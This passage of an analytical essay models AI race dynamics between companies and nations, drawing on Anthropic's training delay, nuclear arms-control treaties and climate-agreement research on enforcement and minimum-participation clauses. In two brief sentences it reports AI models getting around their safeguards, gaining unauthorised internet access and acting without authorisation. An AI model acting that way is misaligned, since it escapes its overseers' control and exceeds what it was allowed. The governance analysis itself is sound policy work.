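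No incident prompted Anthropic's next step, which makes it easier to interpret. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described the decision as proactive. He also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

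*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay that no rival matched would use up half of a three-month lead.

The delay is also only partial, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The share of Anthropic's resources devoted to safety has therefore presumably risen, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much without knowing how it divides the rest of its staff and computing power.

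Within hours, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. It may not have been a response, since they could hardly have settled that position so quickly and both companies were taking part in a months-long debate. Lotz notes that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The November essay made proposals, which is much easier than delaying training.

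### What a waiting period says about the response curve

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives a rare hint about how much a company will do alone. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure. Amodei wants the law to impose the longer wait on every frontier company.

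Suppose that no rival has a waiting period now, and that Anthropic would willingly wait 60 days if all its rivals did. Its response curve then passes through two points, 14 days when rivals wait 0 days and 60 days when they wait 60. The average slope between them is 46/60, or about 0.77.

Two very different curves pass through those points, so the points alone don't show whether there is a threshold. Anthropic might add about three days for every four that its rivals added. If its rivals behaved the same way, every company would gradually move to 60 days, and there would be no threshold. Alternatively, Anthropic might stay near 14 days until its rivals reached 30, then rise to almost 60 by the time they reached 40. Both 14 and 60 days would then be stable, with a threshold at around 35.

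Even the points are uncertain. A company might accept 60 days by law but not match a rival's voluntary 60 days, because a law that binds everyone is more reliable than a rival's promise. The 14 days may also change, since Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei's reasoning suggests that restraint depends on what rivals do. He argues that a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. A company that ignored its rivals would have no reason to make either argument. But he makes these arguments in public, his company would benefit if its competitors slowed down, and he doesn't say how much restraint it would show in return.

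Companies also influence each other by means other than fear. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic spreads its safety practices. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and Amodei says that those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, which induces others to race as well. If both are right, a safer and faster Anthropic would lead its rivals both to adopt better practices and to speed up, and their safety shares could rise or fall as a result.

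Outside evaluation could eventually provide better evidence. UNN reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, independently evaluate its models and safety practices. Comparable reports from several companies would let researchers see whether one company's safety effort changes after another's does. The reports might also shorten the monitoring lag if rivals could read them.

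### Governments

States have so far done less than companies. Before Washington and Beijing agreed to begin their AI dialogue, an analysis by the British policy institute Chatham House described a deadlock. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments hope for an advantage the other could not match.

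This deadlock is equally consistent with a low-safety regime in a model with two regimes and with a prisoner's dilemma that has only one outcome. Chatham House expects that durable governance, if it emerges, will follow a crisis in which the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordination. Such a crisis would change incentives and could move governments toward more restraint in either kind of model, but the restraint could outlast the memory of the crisis only if there are two regimes.

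The dialogue shows that the two governments can at least agree to talk. But it doesn't limit either side's AI development or commit either to a level of safety spending, so it is not yet an intermediate governance outcome.

### Partial limits on nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control has a much longer record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. The most ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States put it to the United Nations after the Second World War, and it would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Some of the reviewed works conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

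Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas of this kind that would normally have seemed naive. The shock of the atomic bomb made this possible, but the opportunity closed as the Cold War set in. In a two-regime model, this could be read as a shock that didn't carry the superpowers over the threshold, but one could just as easily say that there was no second regime to reach.

Less ambitious limits did better. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted the spread of nuclear weapons while letting existing nuclear powers keep theirs. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced a five-year freeze on the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Both governments kept observing SALT ceilings into the 1980s, although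 the second agreement never came into force.

All of these lie between an unrestrained race and full restraint, and they lasted far longer than governments take to change a budget or a testing programme. A slow transition can also stay at an intermediate level for a long time, as in the invented equation with two hollows when the incentive is just past the fold. But the delay there is long only if the incentive is within about 3% of the critical value, and it is very unlikely that several treaties were all that close to a fold. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which have lasted for more than half a century, look more like stable outcomes that standing obligations support.

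SALT is a less clear case because it limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added warheads while respecting the ceilings. Someone who counted only launchers would see stable restraint and miss the race in warheads. The test ban has a milder version of this problem, since testing continued underground for decades. Similarly, a limit on AI pretraining might hold while companies moved their effort into other kinds of research.

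The deeper cuts in arsenals that came later don't show whether SALT helped bring them about, because they followed the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers' reasons for arming had changed. SALT may have moved the two countries past a threshold, or their new circumstances may have led to large reductions from any starting point.

Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison with AI: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the dangers, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Satellites could count missile silos but cannot count training runs. In work that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely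 until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The nuclear treaties are therefore good evidence that rivals can sustain partial limits, but weaker evidence that today's major powers can do so with AI.

### From direction to slope

The experiment and the companies' conduct make it likely that rivals tend to move in the same direction, becoming less careful when others do and more willing to hold back when others will. The two-nation model also needs a response slope above 1 in the middle of the range. The slope in the experiment was only 0.21, but the participants were strangers competing for £2, and nothing suggests that this figure carries over to companies or states.

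To measure the slope for real developers, researchers would need a change in one company's safety effort that was unrelated to its rivals' circumstances. A law that applied in only one country could provide this, as could an accident that frightened only one company. The incidents of summer 2026 don't fit, because both OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with agents that had acted without authorisation. Anthropic's November delay is a better opportunity, since no incident caused it. If OpenAI or Google postponed a comparable training run in early 2027 without a safety problem of its own, that would be reasonable evidence that it was responding to Anthropic's restraint.

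Even a clean case like this would give the slope at only one level of safety effort. Locating a threshold would require observing rivals that started on either side of it and moved apart. Evidence of a second attractor would require a period in which leading developers all showed restraint, one of them relaxed it, and the others got that developer to resume it instead of following its lead. AI companies have not yet shown joint restraint for long enough for this to happen.

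## Whether intermediate governance can be reached and held

If competition between nations has two stable regimes, half-measures may look pointless. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Competition between nations over AI is bistable.
2. Levels of safety effort between the two regimes are unstable.
3. Nobody can hold an unstable level.
4. Partial measures therefore fail unless they carry the nations past the threshold.

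A government that accepts the argument that intermediate governance can't be reached and held should save its political capital for one large push. If the argument is wrong, it will miss gains it could have made and kept.

### The first two premises

Nobody has established the first premise. It requires a response slope above 1 somewhere in the middle of the range, and the only measured slope, from a laboratory race experiment with small stakes, is about 0.21. If the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, only the low regime exists.

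Research on climate change gives another reason for doubt. If countries know the level of warming at which catastrophe begins, each may gain by cutting emissions as long as enough others do, which gives two equilibria. But *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about that level turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30% and 10% of the level before fear of crossing it leads countries to cooperate. This level marks where physical danger begins, not a boundary between basins of attraction. Nobody has located a comparable danger point for AI capability with that precision.

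If the first premise is false and there is only one regime, saving up for one large push is the worst available policy. There is no threshold to cross, so the effect of any temporary push fades, and gains last only if the measures that produce them stay in place.

In the two-nation illustration, the second premise holds for equal nations with strong matching, but only for shares between about 0.18 and 0.46.

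### Holding an unstable level

The third premise conflates the claim that an unstable level doesn't last by itself with the claim that nobody can make it last. Even the first claim depends on the time available.

In the illustration, the unit of time is the "adjustment time", in which a nation closes about 63% of the distance to a fixed target. Close to the threshold of 0.3, a disturbance that affects both nations grows at a rate of only 1/6 per adjustment time. If both nations start at 0.29, or both at 0.31, they therefore take about 14 adjustment times to move 0.1 away from the threshold.

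If governments need a year to adjust, an unstable middle level could last over a decade. That may be longer than it needs to last, for instance if the purpose is to get through a few dangerous years until better safety methods exist. If they adjust in three months, the same drift away from the middle level takes about three and a half years.

The delay depends on starting close to the threshold. Nations that start at 0.25 fall to 0.20 in about five adjustment times. Starting at 0.299 instead of 0.29 adds nearly 14 adjustment times, but lowering that start by 0.003, to 0.296, would remove more than half of the added time.

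Enforcement can do more than buy time. Suppose an agreement sets a safety share of 0.3, and something pushes each nation back towards it in proportion to its deviation:

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + f(s₂) − k(s₁ − 0.3)

ds₂/dt = −s₂ + f(s₁) − k(s₂ − 0.3)

Here k is the strength of enforcement. If both nations have the same share s, it changes at the rate

(s − 0.3) × [(s − 0.1)(0.6 − s)/(0.27 + s²) − k]

The fraction in the bracket is largest at s = 0.3, where it equals 1/6. If k is above 1/6, the bracket is negative at every share, so the share moves toward 0.3 from either side. The agreed level is then the only rest point, and it is stable.

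Weaker enforcement leaves two regimes but brings them closer together. With k = 0.1, the race settles at 0.17 instead of 0.10, and restraint settles at 0.47 instead of 0.60. Restraint settles lower because the rule also pulls down shares above 0.3, which a sensible treaty would not do. If the rule applies only to shortfalls and k is above 1/6, nations below 0.3 rise to 0.3, and a small upward disturbance then carries them to 0.6.

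In practice, k would stand for a combination of monitoring and penalties. Inspectors would have to measure each nation's safety share, and the penalty would have to grow with the shortfall, as a fine for each missing percentage point would. Under a treaty that distinguishes only between compliance and breach, a nation just below the required share would face the same penalty as one that had abandoned safety work altogether.

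The monitoring also has to be accurate and prompt. Suppose k is 1/3, twice the minimum, and both nations make their safety shares look 0.02 higher than they are. The real shares then settle at about 0.26 instead of 0.3. The shortfall is twice the exaggeration because each nation also reduces its effort when the other does. If the penalties are based on old measurements, the shares overshoot 0.3 in both directions. When k is 1/3, the shares stay stable at 0.3 only if the measurements are less than about 3.6 adjustment times old. If the measurements are more than six adjustment times old, no value of k keeps the shares stable at 0.3.

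People who would benefit from enforcement don't always set it up. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment in which groups managed a shared pool of resources and could discuss how to do it. Nearly all (96%) made a conservation agreement, but only about a third created a way to enforce it. Groups with enforcement earned a median of 398 tokens, against 358 for the others. But the groups with enforcement had chosen it, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

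The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, but a defender of the argument has a good reply. Holding both nations at 0.3 requires accurate monitoring and credible penalties for as long as the agreement lasts. A body that could do this could also push both nations' shares slightly above 0.3, after which the shares would climb to 0.6 and stay there without enforcement. An agreement is hardest to maintain in the middle, because rivals' own responses undermine it most there. A partial agreement also has to survive every change of government. If enforcement stops while the shares are slightly below 0.3, the race returns.

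This reply assumes that the regime of restraint exists. With weaker matching, there may be no high regime to reach, and a large enough constant incentive can hold governance at an intermediate level without enforcement. But the reply explains why someone who accepts the first premise might reasonably prefer a push past the threshold to a permanent effort to stay near it.

### Pushing both nations out of the race

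In the illustration, the race regime disappears once both nations raise a, their unconditional effort, from 0.067 to just over 0.080. One nation can also end the race alone by raising its own a to about 0.093. Its increase is about twice what each nation would need if both acted, so the total increase is nearly the same. Its rival follows because it responds strongly to the first nation's share.

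The increase has to last only until the shares pass 0.3, and how long that takes depends on its size:

| Both nations raise a from 0.067 to | Adjustment times before the shares pass 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.081 | 69 |
| 0.10 | 8.3 |
| 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 |

An increase in a that barely clears the fold is almost useless as a temporary measure, because the shares move very slowly past the point where the race regime used to be. Larger increases don't have to last as long and take less total effort. Total effort, measured as the increase in a multiplied by its duration, is about 1.0 for the first row, 0.24 for the third and 0.21 for the last.

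If the nations end the increase to 0.12 after four adjustment times, their shares have reached only about 0.27. The shares then drift down, passing 0.20 about nine adjustment times later, and the effort has no lasting effect. If the nations keep the increase for five adjustment times, the shares reach 0.33 and continue to rise, though they take another 15 adjustment times to reach 0.5. This pattern follows from the fourth step. After either push, the shares move slowly at first, so a government that doesn't know where the threshold is couldn't tell from the level of effort whether it had done enough.

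The best kind of incentive may also change as cooperation grows. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* models climate cooperation and finds that the best policy uses only rewards while few participants cooperate, then switches to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level. The paper concedes that this is unlikely to be realistic for climate agreements, because punishment is very hard to arrange between countries.

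### Treaties that wait for enough members

In his slides on climate policy, Barrett argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and that negotiators should therefore design agreements that need mainly coordination.

One way to do this is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until a stated number of countries have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all international environmental treaties contain one, although little is known about how well they work.

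For two rivals, the clause removes one of the main obstacles to restraint. A government in a trust dilemma races if it fears that it will hold back alone. Under the clause, neither side has any obligation until both have joined, so signing can't leave a government holding back alone. The same is true in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both sides comply once the treaty is in force.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show how the clause works with more countries. In one version of their game, a prisoner's dilemma, five countries decide whether to contribute to a public good. A country that contributes loses 5 points and gives every country 2, including itself, so contributing leaves it 3 points worse off whatever the others do.

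The countries can change the game by linking it to trade. Free trade with each partner is worth 3 points, but under the linked agreement contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other and lose that gain. A country's total payoff then depends on what the other four do:

| Other countries that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
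| Payoff from not contributing | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Contributing pays once three of the other four countries contribute. There are now two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does. In general, for N countries, joining pays if the number of other members is above

(N − 1)/2 + (net cost of contributing)/(2 × gain from trade with one partner)

Here that is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5. The first term alone equals half the number of other countries, so the total is more than half, and a country that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out does better by staying out. Linking the issues makes full cooperation an equilibrium, but cautious governments would not choose it under the even-odds rule.

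A treaty that takes effect only once three countries have signed avoids this problem. If fewer than three sign, those that do have no obligations, so they lose nothing. If three sign, the remaining two gain by joining.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on groups of five students at two German universities. In some groups, a single vote started the linked game, and each player then chose whether to contribute. In others, the linked game began only if enough players voted for it, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute.

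| Gain from trade | Votes needed | Groups that tried linking | How they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 1 of 5 | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated, 4 failed |
| high | 3 of 5 | 19 of 20 | almost all coordinated |
| low | 1 of 5 | 20 of 20 | fewer than half coordinated |
| low | 4 of 5 | about 15 of 20 | those that tried coordinated |

The clause therefore made groups that tried more likely to succeed, but when gains from trade were low, it also stopped some groups from trying. The groups that tried under the clause succeeded partly because the rules forced most of their members to contribute.

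The same model can also produce a lasting partial agreement if outsiders can't retaliate against tariffs. Suppose there are five countries, staying out saves a country 3 points, and each member's tariff gains that member 1 point per outsider and takes 0.4 points from each outsider. The first country to join gains 4 − 3 = 1 point, and the second gains 3 + 0.4 − 3 = 0.4. The third would lose 0.2, so membership stops at two. The group's total contribution is therefore stable at an intermediate level, even though each country either contributes or doesn't. But Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that a promise not to retaliate would be credible.

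The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in the relevant chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also set its minimum membership with the tipping point in mind, so that early members would draw in the rest. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because so few countries develop the most advanced systems. If only the United States and China matter to an agreement, there is no group of early members to draw in others, and a minimum-membership clause only ensures that neither country is bound before the other.

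A minimum-participation clause also does not ensure that members keep their promises after they join. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines treaties in which each country promises to match the other's cuts by a factor that it chooses. These promises must be binding, because if either country can go back on them, the original outcome returns. Compliance is a particular concern for AI because research can be hidden, so the clause would have to come with monitoring.

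### Exchanging technology for restraint

A treaty can also give one side something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its technology and the lagging state gives up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

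Both states in the model can pay for research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that harms both of them. Each new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting benefit for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to what they would have done without it, which may be a race that continues until one of them wins.

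The leader can be certain of finishing first and no longer suffers from the laggard's failures. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free but gives up its chance of winning.

When everyday advances in AI are valuable enough that the laggard would otherwise never stop competing, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a deal is possible only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway.

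Higher stakes can help sustain a deal. If the loss from finishing second in that example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would never keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that a middle range of gaps allows a deal when the stakes of transformative AI are high enough, discoveries come quickly enough, each discovery is unlikely to be the final one, and everyday advances have moderate value. If everyday advances are too valuable, no gap allows a deal.

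Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing technology works. Under a cash deal, the leader's continued research widens the gap until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point, so the deal may collapse at the outset. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

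Some of these bargains hold even when monitoring is very poor. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still comply if transformative AI is far off or if failures are frequent or severe. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. This can work too, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating.

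Stafford and Trager interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this kind. The first American and Soviet draft only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final text guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians reject this interpretation, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons later.

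The bargain would be a partial outcome, since one state stops while the other continues towards transformative AI. It is only as robust as the threat behind it. The states don't return to the deal after a violation, so it is a strategic equilibrium but not an attractor. The model doesn't include a safety share, although Stafford and Trager suggest that removing one competitor would reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

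Export controls would be a more immediate obstacle to a deal between the United States and China. Stafford and Trager count not imposing them as one way to share technology, whereas Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development would keep American controls on China in place. China would also have to accept finishing second in a race that both governments consider decisive.

### Whether small steps help later ones

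A partial measure that does not cross the threshold by itself can still make the next measure easier, which the fourth step of the argument leaves out. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends that nations set progressively stronger, achievable milestones for cooperation on AI. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that wait until risks are unmistakable before building capacity will probably miss the time when a proportionate response is possible.

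In the illustration, a small measure that can't end the race by itself still shortens the later push needed to end it, provided that the measure lasts. If both nations permanently raise *a* to 0.075, the race regime rises to 0.13 and the threshold falls from 0.30 to about 0.25. A later push then has to cover a distance of less than 0.12 instead of 0.20, and a temporary increase in *a* to 0.12 needs to last only 2.8 adjustment times instead of 4.5.

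Inspectors, shared definitions and experience of each other's reporting would also increase k, the strength with which an agreement can correct deviations. None of this requires the first agreement to limit AI development much.

Political will may run out, however, because governments that have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. If, as a result, they later raise a only to 0.10 instead of 0.12, the push has to last 5.4 adjustment times, longer than it would have without the first law. Small steps therefore help only if they don't use up too much of the support for larger ones. The illustration can't show which effect is stronger, since it doesn't model where political will comes from.

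A weak agreement can also make people believe that more has changed than has. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players agreed on a common goal, pledged contributions and then decided what to give, without knowing exactly how much they needed to avoid a catastrophe. According to Barrett's slides on their work, adding a review of the players' pledges raised the goals and the pledges but not the contributions, so an observer who followed only the announcements would have seen progress.

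The effect of a weak agreement is hard to measure, even afterwards. Barrett points out in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that nobody observes what countries would have done without the agreement, so it is hard to know whether they did more because of it. It is similarly hard to know whether an AI company's promise to delay changed anything if the company might have needed the delay for technical reasons.

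More transparency doesn't always make rivals safer. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that when states learn about their rivals' capabilities, they have less reason to take risks if the gap is wide and more reason if the race is close. Reports on safety practices would avoid some of this danger if they revealed little about capability, but an inspector who examines an advanced system will usually learn something about both.

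### When one number hides several policies

The argument against partial governance also assumes that governance has a single level. Real agreements contain several kinds of obligation, such as reporting incidents, securing models against theft, testing them before release and limiting capability. Rivals may respond very differently to each.

Suppose that two nations report 80% of serious AI incidents and restrict 10% of the dangerous research that they could restrict. An index that averages the two figures would be 0.45, inside the unstable band of the illustration. But this average describes neither policy, and both might be stable. A nation loses little by reporting an incident when its rival doesn't, so it has little reason to stop reporting if the rival becomes careless. Limits on capability make it lose ground in the race, so they may be stuck in a low regime.

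An index that averages several obligations can also hide the collapse of one of them. If reporting rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while limits on capability fall from 0.4 to 0.1, the index stays at 0.3 and the agreement looks stable. To find out whether an intermediate agreement will last, researchers would have to track each obligation separately and estimate how nations respond to their rivals on each one.

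The obligations may also affect each other. Incident reports can give inspectors some of the information they need to enforce limits, so strong reporting could eventually help move the limits out of their low regime. Or reporting may satisfy public demand for action and leave the limits where they are. Barrett recommends splitting the climate change problem into separate but linked agreements. For AI, this approach would let governments secure the parts that rivals have little reason to undercut, without waiting for agreement on the limits that would need a coordinated push.
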